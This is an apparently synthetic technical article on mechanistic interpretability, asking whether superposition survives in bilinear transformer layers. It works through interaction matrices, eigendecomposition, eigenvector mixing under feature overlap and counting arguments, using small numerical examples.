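# Whether superposition survives in bilinear layers

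## Bilinear layers, superposition and the question

A bilinear layer is a neural-network layer that multiplies two linear maps of its input entry by entry and applies no other nonlinear function. Its formula is P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)), where x is the input vector, W, V and P are learned weight matrices, and ⊙ is entrywise multiplication. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, a bilinear layer can replace the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the block that transforms the vector at each position in the text. Interest in bilinear layers comes mostly from mechanistic interpretability, the effort to explain what a network does from its internal computations. The layer's weights form a three-way array of numbers, which researchers can decompose with linear algebra without running the network on any data.

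It is an open question whether each part that comes out of the algebra represents one property of the input or a mixture of several, as neurons often do. Many researchers believe that networks represent more properties in a layer than the layer has dimensions, which is called superposition, and that this is a main reason why single neurons are so hard to interpret. Removing the activation function makes a layer easier to write down, but it does not necessarily eliminate superposition.

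### Features, superposition and polysemanticity

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, which are the numbers the layer produces for a given input. If "the text is in French" were a feature, for example, the activation vector would move along one fixed direction whenever the text is French. If f₁, f₂ and so on are feature directions and a₁, a₂ and so on are their strengths on a given input, the activation vector is a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …. There is no settled definition of "feature". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three working definitions without committing to one, while Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, allow any geometric structure that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. Work on bilinear layers mostly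 starts from the narrower definition of a feature as a direction.

Superposition means representing more features than a space has dimensions, so that their directions cannot all be orthogonal. For example, suppose three features lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the second is active, with strength 1, a read-out along the direction of the first returns −½ instead of 0. This error is called interference. Networks can tolerate it when features are sparse (few are active at once), and an activation function such as ReLU can filter some of it out. Elhage and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on synthetic sparse data and found that the networks stored more features than they had dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also requires that some single decoder be able to recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy. Without that condition,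 a layer that had lost information would also count as having superposition.

A component is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features, like a neuron that fires both for pictures of dice and for pages of poetry, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. Superposition is easy to confuse with polysemanticity because it produces it, but polysemanticity can also have other causes. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features lie along the two axes of a plane, so each neuron carries one of them. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions remain orthogonal, so the features don't interfere, and rotating back restores the original code. Barez and colleagues also cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who showed that polysemantic neurons can arise in training even when there are no more features than neurons. Barez and colleagues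 add that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models.

Choosing better axes fixes a rotated code, but no set of orthogonal axes can fix superposition, because there are more features than axes. Someone who decomposes a bilinear layer and finds a part that mixes two features therefore still has to work out which of the two problems caused the mixing.

A privileged basis is a set of directions that the architecture or the weights single out, which makes features more likely to align with them. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the neurons of a ReLU layer are special directions. Word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a model's input, have no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues explain that applying any invertible matrix M to the embeddings and M⁻¹ to the weights that read them changes the coordinates but not what the model computes, so the individual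 coordinates have no special significance.

When there is no privileged basis, researchers often look for feature directions by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) describes doing this in one small language model, where vectors of 512 numbers were rewritten as sums of 30 directions out of 2,048. Such directions are only candidates for features. Shi and colleagues cite work in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

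### From a ReLU layer to an interaction matrix

An ordinary MLP layer with the ReLU activation computes P ReLU(Wx). Each row of W forms a weighted sum of the inputs, ReLU replaces negative sums with zero, and P mixes the results into the output. Which sums are positive depends on the whole input, so W and P alone do not give a simple formula for the output.

A gated linear unit (GLU) adds a second input matrix and computes P((Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx)), where σ is again an activation function. The factor σ(Vx) is the gate, which scales each entry of Wx up or down. SwiGLU, a GLU with a smooth activation called Swish, is common in open language models such as Llama 3. Removing σ from the GLU gives the bilinear layer, P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)).

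One entry of (Wx) ⊙ (Vx) is a hidden unit. If w and v are the matching rows of W and V, written as column vectors, the unit computes

(wᵀx)(vᵀx) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x.

Here wvᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is wᵢvⱼ, the unit's weight on the product xᵢxⱼ.

Suppose a layer has two inputs, one hidden unit and an output weight of 1, with w = (1, 2) and v = (3, 1). On the input x = (2, 1), the read-outs w·x and v·x are 4 and 7, so the unit's value is 28. The matrix wvᵀ has rows (3, 1) and (6, 2), and xᵀ(wvᵀ)x = 12 + 2 + 12 + 2 = 28. For a general input, the unit computes 3x₁² + 7x₁x₂ + 2x₂².

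The two off-diagonal entries affect this polynomial only through their sum, 1 + 6 = 7, because x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same number. Replacing both with their average therefore leaves the output unchanged and gives the symmetric matrix with rows (3, 3.5) and (3.5, 2). This removes the antisymmetric part, with rows (0, −2.5) and (2.5, 0), which contributes −2.5x₁x₂ + 2.5x₂x₁ = 0 on every input. Pearce and colleagues make this replacement throughout because a symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues and orthogonal eigenvectors.

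With many hidden units and many outputs, the same bookkeeping yields the bilinear tensor B, the three-way array of weights for how each pair of inputs contributes to each output:

Bₖᵢⱼ = Σₕ Pₖₕ Wₕᵢ Vₕⱼ,

where h runs over the hidden units, k over the outputs, and i and j over the inputs. Usually an analyst cares about one direction u in the output space, for instance the direction that raises an image classifier's score for the digit 5. Adding up the slices of B with weights uₖ, and symmetrising the sum, gives the interaction matrix Q for that direction. The layer's output along u is then xᵀQx.

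A layer of this form is purely quadratic, so doubling x multiplies the output by four, and x and −x give the same output. Adding biases can introduce lower-order terms. For example, if the unit above computes (x₁ + 2x₂ + 1)(3x₁ + x₂), the bias adds the linear terms 3x₁ and x₂. Appending a constant 1 to the input lets us write the whole expression as xᵀQx again. Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their experiments because they found that the models did no worse without them, though a learned threshold did help on one image task.

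### What "exact" covers

The rewriting is exact and needs no data. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes tensor theory's contribution to interpretability as a way to write down a model's computation so that its structure becomes visible, and includes bilinear MLPs among its examples. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) states that two bilinear layers compute the same function if and only if their symmetrised tensors are equal. Their weight matrices can differ. In the example, swapping w and v transposes wvᵀ but doesn't change the function. Adding the outputs of two hidden units, x₁(3x₁ + 7x₂) and x₂(2x₂), also gives the same polynomial as the single unit. The function therefore determines the interaction matrix but not the hidden units, which are one of many ways to implement it, so reading the matrix has a real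 advantage over reading individual neurons.

It is a gain in bookkeeping, however. The rewriting of the weights is exact, but exactness does not establish what the parts mean or which parts to use, because many sets of parts are exact. Substituting x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₁ − z₂ in the example gives 12z₁² + 2z₁z₂ − 2z₂², which is also correct on every input. Every invertible change of coordinates produces another such version. If x₁ means "the text is in French" and x₂ means "the text mentions a dog", the first version is readable and the second is hard to interpret, but both are equally valid algebraically. The eigenvectors of Pearce and colleagues' interaction matrices often look interpretable, but they write that nothing guarantees that each one is monosemantic.

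### Sharkey's argument from pairwise interactions

The case for expecting meaning as well as exactness goes back to Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*. Suppose that the input is a sum of features, x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …. Putting this sum into xᵀQx gives

Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ (fᵢᵀQfⱼ).

The interaction coefficient fᵢᵀQfⱼ measures how strongly features i and j together drive the chosen output. Every output of the layer is a sum of contributions from pairs of input features, including each feature paired with itself, so an analyst can study one pair at a time and add up the results.

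ReLU layers do not allow this. Consider a single neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − c), where each of three features a, b and c is either 0 or 1. Alone, the features produce outputs of 1, 1 and 0. In pairs, a with b produces 2, and c with either of the others produces 0. With all three active, the neuron outputs 1. If the features interacted only in pairs, that output would equal the sum over the pairs minus the sum over the single features, 2 − 2 = 0. The difference is a joint effect of all three features, and with more features active there can be joint effects of four, five or more.

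Sharkey makes the same contrast using a "modifier" vector. He writes a ReLU layer as m(x) ⊙ (Wx), where the modifier m(x) is a vector of zeros and ones that selects which entries of Wx to keep. In general, the only way to find m(x) is to run the layer, so an explanation that starts from m(x) is circular. In a bilinear layer, the output of one of the two linear maps serves as the modifier, and it is a linear function of the input features, which analysts know how to handle.

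This gave Sharkey hope for understanding large networks. If a large network represents exponentially many features, as some researchers suspect, no one will ever list them all. But people can understand a computer program by reading its code, without listing all its possible runs, an analogy Sharkey takes from Chris Olah. In the same way, one might understand how a bilinear layer constructs its features from a smaller set of simpler ones, without listing every feature it constructs.

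The algebra in this argument is sound, but it leaves a good deal open. The expansion holds for any vectors that add up to x, whether or not they mean anything, so we need to know the features before we can use it to find their interactions. Sharkey also allows the dictionary of input features to be larger than the input space, so he assumes superposition in the input. There can also be many pairwise interactions. A dictionary of 2,048 input features has about 2.1 million distinct interaction coefficients for each output direction, and whether most of them are small enough to ignore has to be measured.

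Describing construction requires a choice of basic directions to construct from, and Sharkey concedes that this choice "will always be somewhat arbitrary", because linear maps do not imply a privileged basis. He first suggests using singular vectors of the weight matrices, the directions that a matrix stretches most. He then argues that independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, may do better. That method needs the network's activations on a data set, so it loses part of the advantage of working from weights alone. He labelled this part of the note speculative and left the test to later experiments, including some that would limit superposition during training.

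### Performance

This would matter little in practice if bilinear layers made poor language models. The early evidence comes from Noam Shazeer's 2020 comparison of GLU variants. Sharkey reports that, at about 120 million parameters, bilinear layers performed at least as well per parameter as layers with ReLU or the similar GELU activation, and only slightly worse than SwiGLU layers.

Pearce and colleagues repeated the comparison with six-layer transformers of roughly 30 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. They measured the loss, the average error in predicting the next piece of text. After equal numbers of passes through the data, the bilinear model reached a loss of 1.337 and the SwiGLU model 1.321. SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes to match the bilinear model's final loss. With equal training time, the losses were nearly identical, at 1.337 for the bilinear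 model and 1.336 for SwiGLU, although faster code for one of the variants could change that. They also converted TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually removing its activation function during further training. Its loss ended about 0.05 above that of a control model, and the gap was still shrinking. They had enough computing power to try only one conversion schedule.

A tensor transformer also replaces attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text, with a bilinear variant. In an informal test with four models of about 500 million parameters on web text, the tensor variant needed about 4% more batches of data to reach the same loss. Almost all of the increase came from attention, since bilinear and SwiGLU layers performed about equally. The 4% figure is uncertain. The bilinear attention models had about 10% more parameters, and the comparison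 treated training steps as equally fast although standard attention had better-optimised code. At a smaller size, the tensor variants did much worse, possibly because the training settings had been tuned for standard attention. The experimenter's estimate for bilinear attention ranged from 15% worse to 10% better.

So bilinear layers seem to perform almost as well as ordinary MLPs in models of up to about a billion parameters, though these comparisons do not reach the size of the largest current models. The small gap is weak, indirect evidence that superposition survives in bilinear layers in some form. If packing extra features into a layer is part of what makes ordinary MLPs effective, a layer that could not do this should perform noticeably worse. The evidence is weak because small models trained on simple text may not need much packing.

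### Where superposition could sit

"Does a bilinear layer have superposition?" is too coarse a question, because features can share room in four different places.

One place superposition can occur is the layer's input space. In a transformer, the input x comes from the residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. That sum may hold more features than it has dimensions, regardless of the type of MLP that reads it. A read-out wᵀx aimed at one feature also picks up every other feature whose direction overlaps with w. The bilinear layer then multiplies two such read-outs together, so their interference carries into the product.

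The eigenvectors of an interaction matrix are orthogonal input directions, and a matrix on d inputs has only d of them. The output is the sum of the input's squared projections onto these directions, weighted by the eigenvalues. If the output depends on more than d features, or on features that are not orthogonal, the eigenvectors cannot all coincide with features. Pearce and colleagues expect the orthogonality requirement to limit interpretability when many eigenvalues are large.

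Analysts can avoid eigenvectors by working directly with known features and their interaction coefficients, but these features may also have to share dimensions. In the two-input example, suppose the features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), three directions in a plane. The first feature has coefficient 3 with itself and 3.5 with the second. Its coefficient with the third must then be 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 3.5 = 4.6, whether or not that interaction is useful. Training cannot set this coefficient to zero without changing at least one of the other two.

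Finally, each hidden unit can take part in several computations. A unit that computes (x₁ + x₃)(x₂ + x₄) detects the pair x₁ and x₂ as well as the pair x₃ and x₄. It also gives a false alarm when x₁ and x₄ occur together, which is tolerable if they rarely do. If many units are each shared by a different set of pairs, the output matrix P can combine them to approximately recover the individual products. Computation in superposition means sharing units in this way to compute more functions of the features than the layer has hidden units.

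Superposition can appear in one of these places but not another. Hidden units may look mixed while the interaction matrix is simple, because the matrix sums over all the units and does not show what each one contributed. An image classifier with tidy eigenvectors for the digit 5 could still store a hundred features in fifty dimensions, if its score for 5 depends on only a few of them.

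## What an exact eigendecomposition separates and what it mixes

Eigendecomposition is the standard way to break an interaction matrix into parts. For the interaction matrix Q of a chosen output direction, it gives numbers λᵢ and directions vᵢ for which

Q = Σᵢ λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ.

The vᵢ are the eigenvectors, which have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the λᵢ are their eigenvalues. The layer's output along the chosen direction is then

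xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢᵀx)².

In the earlier two-input example, where the output is 3x₁² + 7x₁x₂ + 2x₂², the eigenvectors are roughly (0.76, 0.66) and (0.66, −0.76), with eigenvalues 6.04 and −1.04. On the input (2, 1), the two terms are 28.32 and −0.32, which add up to the correct output of 28. But each eigenvector combines both inputs, even if each input stands for a single feature.

### What the decomposition guarantees

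The decomposition takes its eigenvectors entirely from the weights and reproduces the output exactly on every input. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, count both properties as advantages over sparse autoencoders.

The eigenvectors also do not interact with one another, because the interaction coefficient vᵢᵀQvⱼ is zero whenever i and j differ. A layer with 512 inputs therefore has at most 512 terms to study for each output, instead of 131,328 distinct products of inputs. These zeros depend only on the weights, so two eigenvectors can still be active together on most of the data. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg note that an eigenvector may be easiest to interpret together with others that are often active at the same time.

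Keeping only the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, ignoring sign, gives the closest rank-k approximation to Q, meaning one that needs only k directions. Closeness is measured by the sum of squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. In the example, dropping the eigenvalue −1.04 changes the output only from 28 to 28.32 at (2, 1), but from −2 to 0.06 at (1, −1). This measure of closeness treats all input directions alike, but real data favours some over others, so an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue can matter little in practice. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg sometimes ranked eigenvectors by their average activation instead, which requires data.

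Because of the squaring, v and −v give the same term. Pearce and colleagues compare this to an exclusive "or", because an input that matches either the positive or the negative part of an eigenvector produces a large term, while an input that matches both produces a small one. If a network stored two unrelated features in opposite directions, the square would not distinguish them. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) see the same symmetry as an advantage when both signs of a direction belong to a single concept.

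None of these properties makes an eigenvector monosemantic. Small examples with known features show why.

### Two overlapping features

Suppose two features have directions f₁ and f₂ of length 1, with cosine c between them, and the output adds up their squared read-outs with equal weight. Then Q = f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ. Both f₁ and f₂ have a dot product of 1 + c with the vector f₁ + f₂, so

Q(f₁ + f₂) = (1 + c)(f₁ + f₂).

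The same calculation for the difference gives

Q(f₁ − f₂) = (1 − c)(f₁ − f₂).

The eigenvectors are the sum and difference of the two features, scaled to length 1, with eigenvalues 1 + c and 1 − c.

With c = 0.1, the features are 84 degrees apart, nearly perpendicular, and the top eigenvector lies exactly halfway between them, 42 degrees from each. If only f₁ or only f₂ is active, with strength 1, the two terms of the output are 0.605 and 0.405, so these two numbers are not enough to identify which feature is present. The output is 1.01 in both cases, of which only 0.01 is interference. The amount of mixing in the eigenvectors is therefore a poor guide to the amount of interference in the layer. Making c smaller reduces the interference but leaves the eigenvectors halfway between the features, as long as c is not zero.

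Two features could be perpendicular if they were the only ones in the space. The overlap of 0.1 represents the overlap that superposition causes when the space holds more features.

If f₂ has weight 0.5 instead of 1, the top eigenvector is only about 5.5 degrees from f₁, and most analysts would call it f₁. The other eigenvector is 11.3 degrees from f₂. The top eigenvector leans towards f₂, and the other must stay perpendicular to it, so the other leans away from f₁.

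Statisticians have long studied how eigenvectors turn when a matrix changes slightly, usually because of noise in data. The central result is the Davis–Kahan theorem. In the version proved by Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, the sine of the angle between the old and new eigenvectors is at most twice the size of the change divided by the gap, which is the distance from the old eigenvalue to its nearest neighbour. To apply the theorem here, start with perpendicular features of weights 1 and w and tilt f₂ until its cosine with f₁ is c. The change has size wc and the gap is 1 − w, so the sine is at most 2wc/(1 − w). For c = 0.1, this gives:

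| Weight of f₂ | Gap | Angle between f₁ and the top eigenvector | Largest angle the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4° | 2.9° |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5° | 11.5° |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 18.2° | 53.1° |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 28.3° | no limit |
| 1 | 0 | 42.1° | no limit |

The overlap is the same in every row. The size of the overlap relative to the gap determines the mixing. In a similar example, *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) calls the behaviour of eigenvectors "pathological" and attributes it to a change in the matrix about as large as the gap.

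Eigenvectors can therefore recover features that overlap slightly if the features' weights in the output are well separated. Nothing in training obviously encourages that separation. When two features are equally useful, a network will tend to give them similar weights, which is when the eigenvectors mix them most.

### A product of two features

Bilinear layers are well suited to computing products, and a product of two features works like a logical AND because it is large only if both are present. Suppose the output is (f₁ᵀx)(f₂ᵀx). The interaction matrix is Q = ½(f₁f₂ᵀ + f₂f₁ᵀ), and its eigenvectors are again the sum and the difference of f₁ and f₂. The eigenvalues are now (c + 1)/2 and (c − 1)/2, so one is positive and the other negative.

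Here the eigenvectors mix the features even if c = 0. With perpendicular features of strengths a and b, the decomposition amounts to the identity

ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)².

If a = 1 and b = 0, the terms are 0.25 and −0.25, and they cancel. If a and b are both 1, the terms are 1 and 0. Neither term alone is the AND, since the first is already 0.25 when only one feature is present. An analyst has to read the two eigenvectors together to see what the layer computes.

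Every hidden unit of a bilinear layer is a product of this form. Dooms and colleagues point out that the symmetric matrix of such a product has rank at most 2, and that the product can be written as a signed sum of two squares. In the two-input example, the sum and difference of w = (1, 2) and v = (3, 1), each first scaled to length 1, point along the two eigenvectors found above.

A pair of eigenvalues with opposite signs can also appear when one feature raises the output and another lowers it, so that the output is a² − b². If the features are perpendicular, the eigenvectors are f₁ and f₂ themselves, and each has a clear meaning. But a² − b² also equals (a + b)(a − b), which is an AND of two other directions. The matrix is the same under both readings, so an analyst needs other evidence to tell whether the layer computes an AND.

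### Equal eigenvalues

An exact eigendecomposition does not identify two perpendicular features that contribute equally, as when the output is a² + b². The features do not overlap or interact, but every direction in the plane they span is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. *Unperturbed* (2017) states the general fact that any vector in a subspace spanned by eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue is also an eigenvector.

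Software will return a perpendicular pair of eigenvectors from this plane, but rounding and tiny irregularities in the weights determine which pair. The eigenvectors are f₁ and f₂ if the output is 1.001a² + b², but their sum and difference if it is a² + b² + 0.002ab. Both outputs stay within 0.1% of a² + b² on every input, so a training run could easily end at either.

When two eigenvalues are nearly equal but well separated from the rest, the plane spanned by their eigenvectors is much more stable than the individual eigenvectors. The theorem of Yu and colleagues also covers groups of eigenvectors, for which the relevant gap is between the group's eigenvalues and all the others. An analyst can therefore trust the plane but needs another method to find the axes within it. Dooms and colleagues report something similar for the quadratic dictionaries they trained, where different settings recovered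 much the same subspace but different individual entries.

Overlap and ties can also occur together. For example, suppose three features lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and their squared read-outs contribute equally to the output. The squared read-outs then add up to 1.5 times the squared length of the input, whatever its direction. The decomposition returns an arbitrary pair of perpendicular axes in the plane, and no such pair can account for all three features.

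### Mixing from orthogonality and mixing from the computation

The sum of two squares and the product have the same eigenvectors but mix the features for different reasons. With a cosine of 0.1, an input with feature strengths a and b gives these outputs:

- Sum of squares: 1.01a² + 0.4ab + 1.01b²
- Product: 0.1a² + 1.01ab + 0.1b²

In the sum of squares, the term 0.4ab comes entirely from the overlap between the features and would vanish if they were perpendicular. The squared read-outs along f₁ and f₂ give a description in which each part means one thing. Eigendecomposition cannot return that description, and mixes the features in this case, because it requires orthogonal directions and f₁ and f₂ are not orthogonal.

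In the product, the small terms 0.1a² and 0.1b² come from the overlap, while the large term 1.01ab is what the layer computes. Removing the overlap would leave ab, which no combination of a² and b² can express, so a better set of directions would not help. The analyst has to treat a pair of features as the basic unit, as in the negation circuit that Pearce and colleagues found in a small language model, which combines a word such as "not" with the sentiment of another word.

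The eigenvalues only partly indicate which situation applies. They are 1.1 and 0.9 for the sum of squares and 0.55 and −0.45 for the product, but opposite signs also occur when one feature raises the output and another lowers it. Someone who already knows f₁ and f₂ can determine which situation applies by computing the interaction coefficients, but they didn't need the eigenvectors to find those features.

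Dropping the requirement of orthogonality, as learned dictionaries do, is not enough to recover the features either, because the matrix f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ can be written as the same kind of sum using infinitely many other pairs of vectors. Choosing the right pair requires further information, such as which features tend to occur alone in the data.

### When the task itself has orthogonal parts

The eigenvectors are more promising if the task consists of orthogonal parts to begin with. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, argue that training then keeps the parts separate. Their analysis assumes infinitely small training steps, small initial weights, and a loss equal to half the squared distance between the learned matrix Q and a target matrix. They split the target into orthogonal components with strengths sᵢ and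 follow the strength mᵢ that the network has learned for each one:

dmᵢ/dt = −(aᵢ² + bᵢ²)(mᵢ − sᵢ).

Here aᵢ and bᵢ measure how strongly the two weight matrices already point along component i. The rate depends on how far that component is from its own target, but not on any other component's error. Setting one component's target to zero would therefore remove it from the network without affecting the others.

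The components in this argument are the singular vectors of the target, which for a symmetric matrix are its eigenvectors up to sign. If the target is the sum of two overlapping squares, training keeps f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂ separate, and removing either one damages both features. The result means that bilinear training does not mix orthogonal components, but it does not help separate features in superposition.

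Nema and colleagues also tested the idea with ordinary training. They trained networks in a 32-dimensional space on the sum of two products, then switched the target to the second product alone. When the directions of the two products were orthogonal, the bilinear networks suppressed the first product and kept the second at its full strength of about 60, as did networks with gated activations. Networks with ReLU and other pointwise activations reached only about 30.

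In a harder test, the researchers divided the input into blocks x₁, x₂ and x₃ and used the target x₁ᵀAx₂ + x₂ᵀBx₃, whose two terms share x₂. The active hidden units of the bilinear network specialised in one term or the other, whereas most units in the ReLU network responded to all three blocks. By deleting units, the researchers could remove nearly all of the first term from the bilinear network while keeping more than 90% of its accuracy on the second.

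Eigenvectors would not have revealed this specialisation. If each block is a single number and both weights are 1, the target is x₁x₂ + x₂x₃. Its interaction matrix has two eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues, (1, √2, 1)/2 and (1, −√2, 1)/2, and both have nonzero entries for all three inputs. The hidden units are only one of many ways to implement the function, but they can be easier to interpret than the eigenvectors of the unique interaction matrix.

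The tasks in these experiments had a known algebraic structure. Nema and colleagues caution that the results do not directly imply similar separation in perception or other open-ended tasks, and they offer no formal guarantee outside their idealised setting.

### Several outputs, or none

Each output direction has its own interaction matrix, so an image classifier with ten classes has ten, each with its own eigenvectors. If the layer has 512 inputs, there are up to 5,120 eigenvectors in a 512-dimensional space. Pearce and colleagues note that eigenvectors for the same output are orthogonal but those for different outputs overlap. Two interaction matrices share a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors only if multiplying them in either order gives the same result, and training doesn't require that.

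A single feature can therefore show up as different directions in different outputs. Suppose f₁ and f₂ have cosine 0.1, contribute equally to one output, and f₂ contributes half as much as f₁ to another. The top eigenvector is 42 degrees from f₁ for the first output and 5.5 degrees for the second. Someone comparing these two eigenvectors might conclude that the layer uses two different features about 37 degrees apart, even though f₁ contributes to both outputs.

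Another consequence is interference between eigenvectors. Pearce and colleagues built patterns to add to images so that a classifier would mistake one digit for another, but a pattern along one eigenvector could also activate eigenvectors that belonged to other digits. They therefore used the pseudoinverse (a generalised matrix inverse) of a set of ten eigenvectors to find a direction with a read-out of 1 on the chosen eigenvector and 0 on the other nine. This works for ten eigenvectors, but with 5,120, no direction can have a read-out of 1 on one and 0 on the other 5,119 if those 5,119 span the space.

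The eigenvectors also depend on the choice of output direction. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg started from the output direction for the word "swim" in a one-layer language model. Several of the eigenvectors responded to grammatical patterns that suit almost any verb. Subtracting the average direction of nine other verbs produced eigenvectors more specific to swimming. In a model's last layer, the words or classes it predicts supply output directions. For earlier layers, Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which need data, so the analysis no longer rests on weights alone.

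If no output directions are available, they propose a higher-order singular value decomposition, which finds directions from the tensor itself. The method has three steps:

1. Flatten the bilinear tensor B into a matrix with one row for each output and one column for each pair of inputs.
2. Apply an ordinary singular value decomposition, which writes this matrix as a weighted sum of terms. Each term combines an output direction with a list of weights on pairs of inputs.
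3. Fold each list back into a square interaction matrix and compute its eigenvectors.

The terms with the largest weights show which interaction patterns most affect the outputs as a whole. On handwritten digits, the top output direction roughly separated digits with a strong vertical line from those with a strong horizontal line. Pearce and colleagues did not find this more interpretable than analysing one digit at a time, but they expect the method to become more useful, and to need more computation, as the number of outputs grows. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the full tensor has about 134 million entries.

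Higher-order SVD also requires the output directions to be orthogonal, so it can mix outputs in the same way that eigenvectors mix inputs. Suppose a layer has two outputs whose flattened interaction matrices have length 1 and a cosine of 0.1. The method returns the sum and difference of the two outputs, with weights √1.1 and √0.9, even if each output had a clear meaning by itself.

### Low-rank spectra

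The role of the gap explains why Pearce and colleagues expect eigenvectors to be hardest to interpret when many eigenvalues are large. If 512 eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1, neighbouring values are about 0.004 apart on average. Feature overlaps that change the matrix by only a few thousandths can then rotate individual eigenvectors by large angles.

Their results suggest that such spectra are uncommon where they would matter. In image classifiers, only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large enough to have much effect. In language models, two eigenvectors approximated most of the tested output features with a correlation above 0.75, measured only on inputs where the feature was active. When few eigenvalues are large, there are fewer eigenvectors to interpret, and the gaps between the large eigenvalues are often wider.

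But a low rank does not make the eigenvectors monosemantic. The overlapping squares, the product and the tie are all counterexamples with interaction matrices of rank 2. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg found a real example in their "swim" analysis. Most of the top eigenvectors looked monosemantic, but the strongest positive one responded both to "love to", which a verb can follow, and to mentions of putting on clothes, where "swim" can begin "swimsuit".

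They also give a reason to expect more of this in language models, whose inputs are sparse. If each digit in a data set filled only one quadrant of the image, a single eigenvector would probably contain patterns for all four quadrants. To see why, let a₁ to a₄ be the strengths of four perpendicular features that never occur together. The output a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + a₄² requires four eigenvectors, while (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)² requires one. Since at most one of the strengths is nonzero, the two formulas agree on all the data.

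The shared version needs one hidden unit instead of four. It can also incur a smaller penalty under weight decay, which penalizes the sum of squared weights during training. That sum is at least 12 for four separate squares and about 7.6 for the shared version. Pearce and colleagues found that weight decay reduced the number of important eigenvalues in their image classifiers. This may be because the outputs depend on only a few patterns, but sharing of this kind would also lower the rank. The two explanations predict different outputs for inputs that combine features that rarely occur together. With two of the four features active at strength 1, separate squares give an output of 2 and the shared version gives 4.

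## Counting arguments: more features than dimensions

The four features in the last example were perpendicular, so each could have had its own eigenvector. This is impossible when a space has more features than dimensions. A bilinear layer cannot undo this superposition because it has too few free parameters to treat every pair of features separately.

### Coefficients and free numbers

Suppose the input space has d dimensions and holds m features. A complete description of one output in terms of these features requires the interaction coefficient fᵢᵀQfⱼ for every pair, including each feature paired with itself, for a total of m(m + 1)/2 coefficients. But Q is a symmetric d × d matrix, so it has only d(d + 1)/2 free parameters. The sparse autoencoder that Pearce and colleagues trained on a small language model has d = 512 and m = 2,048, which gives 2,098,176 coefficients and 131,328 free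 parameters, a ratio of about 16 to 1.

Each coefficient is a weighted sum of the entries of Q, so training can set at most 131,328 of them independently, and these determine the other 1,966,848 or more. In the earlier example of three features in a plane, the coefficient between the first and third features had to be 4.6 for the same reason.

The gap between the number of weights and the number of coefficients widens when we include all the outputs. A layer with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units has about 3.1 million weights. If its input and output spaces each hold 2,048 features, there are about 4.3 billion coefficients.

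The count proves that the coefficients depend on one another, but not that the unwanted ones are large. A layer may need only a few hundred large coefficients for each output, and it can work well if the rest are close to zero. Small coefficients are easy to get, since two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.04. They cannot all be zero, because no arrangement of 2,048 directions in 512 dimensions has a root-mean-square cosine below 0.038. How much these small overlaps distort the output therefore depends on how they add up when several features are active at once.

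### Three features in a plane

The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−½, √3/2), f₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

There are six interaction coefficients, but Q has only three free numbers. Suppose the output should be 1 when feature 1 is active and 0 otherwise. Requiring the right output when each feature is active alone determines all three numbers, so Q must be diag(1, −1/3) and the output is x₁² − x₂²/3. The table compares this output with that of a single ReLU unit, ReLU(x₁), when every active feature has strength 1.

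| Active features | Input x | Wanted | x₁² − x₂²/3 | ReLU(x₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | (0.5, −0.87) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | (−1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The quadratic output is correct for single features but wrong for every pair because of the interaction coefficients. Features 2 and 3 have a coefficient of ½ with each other, which enters the output twice, so the output is 1 instead of 0 when both are present. Feature 1 has a coefficient of −½ with each of the others, which cancels feature 1's contribution when one of them is present.

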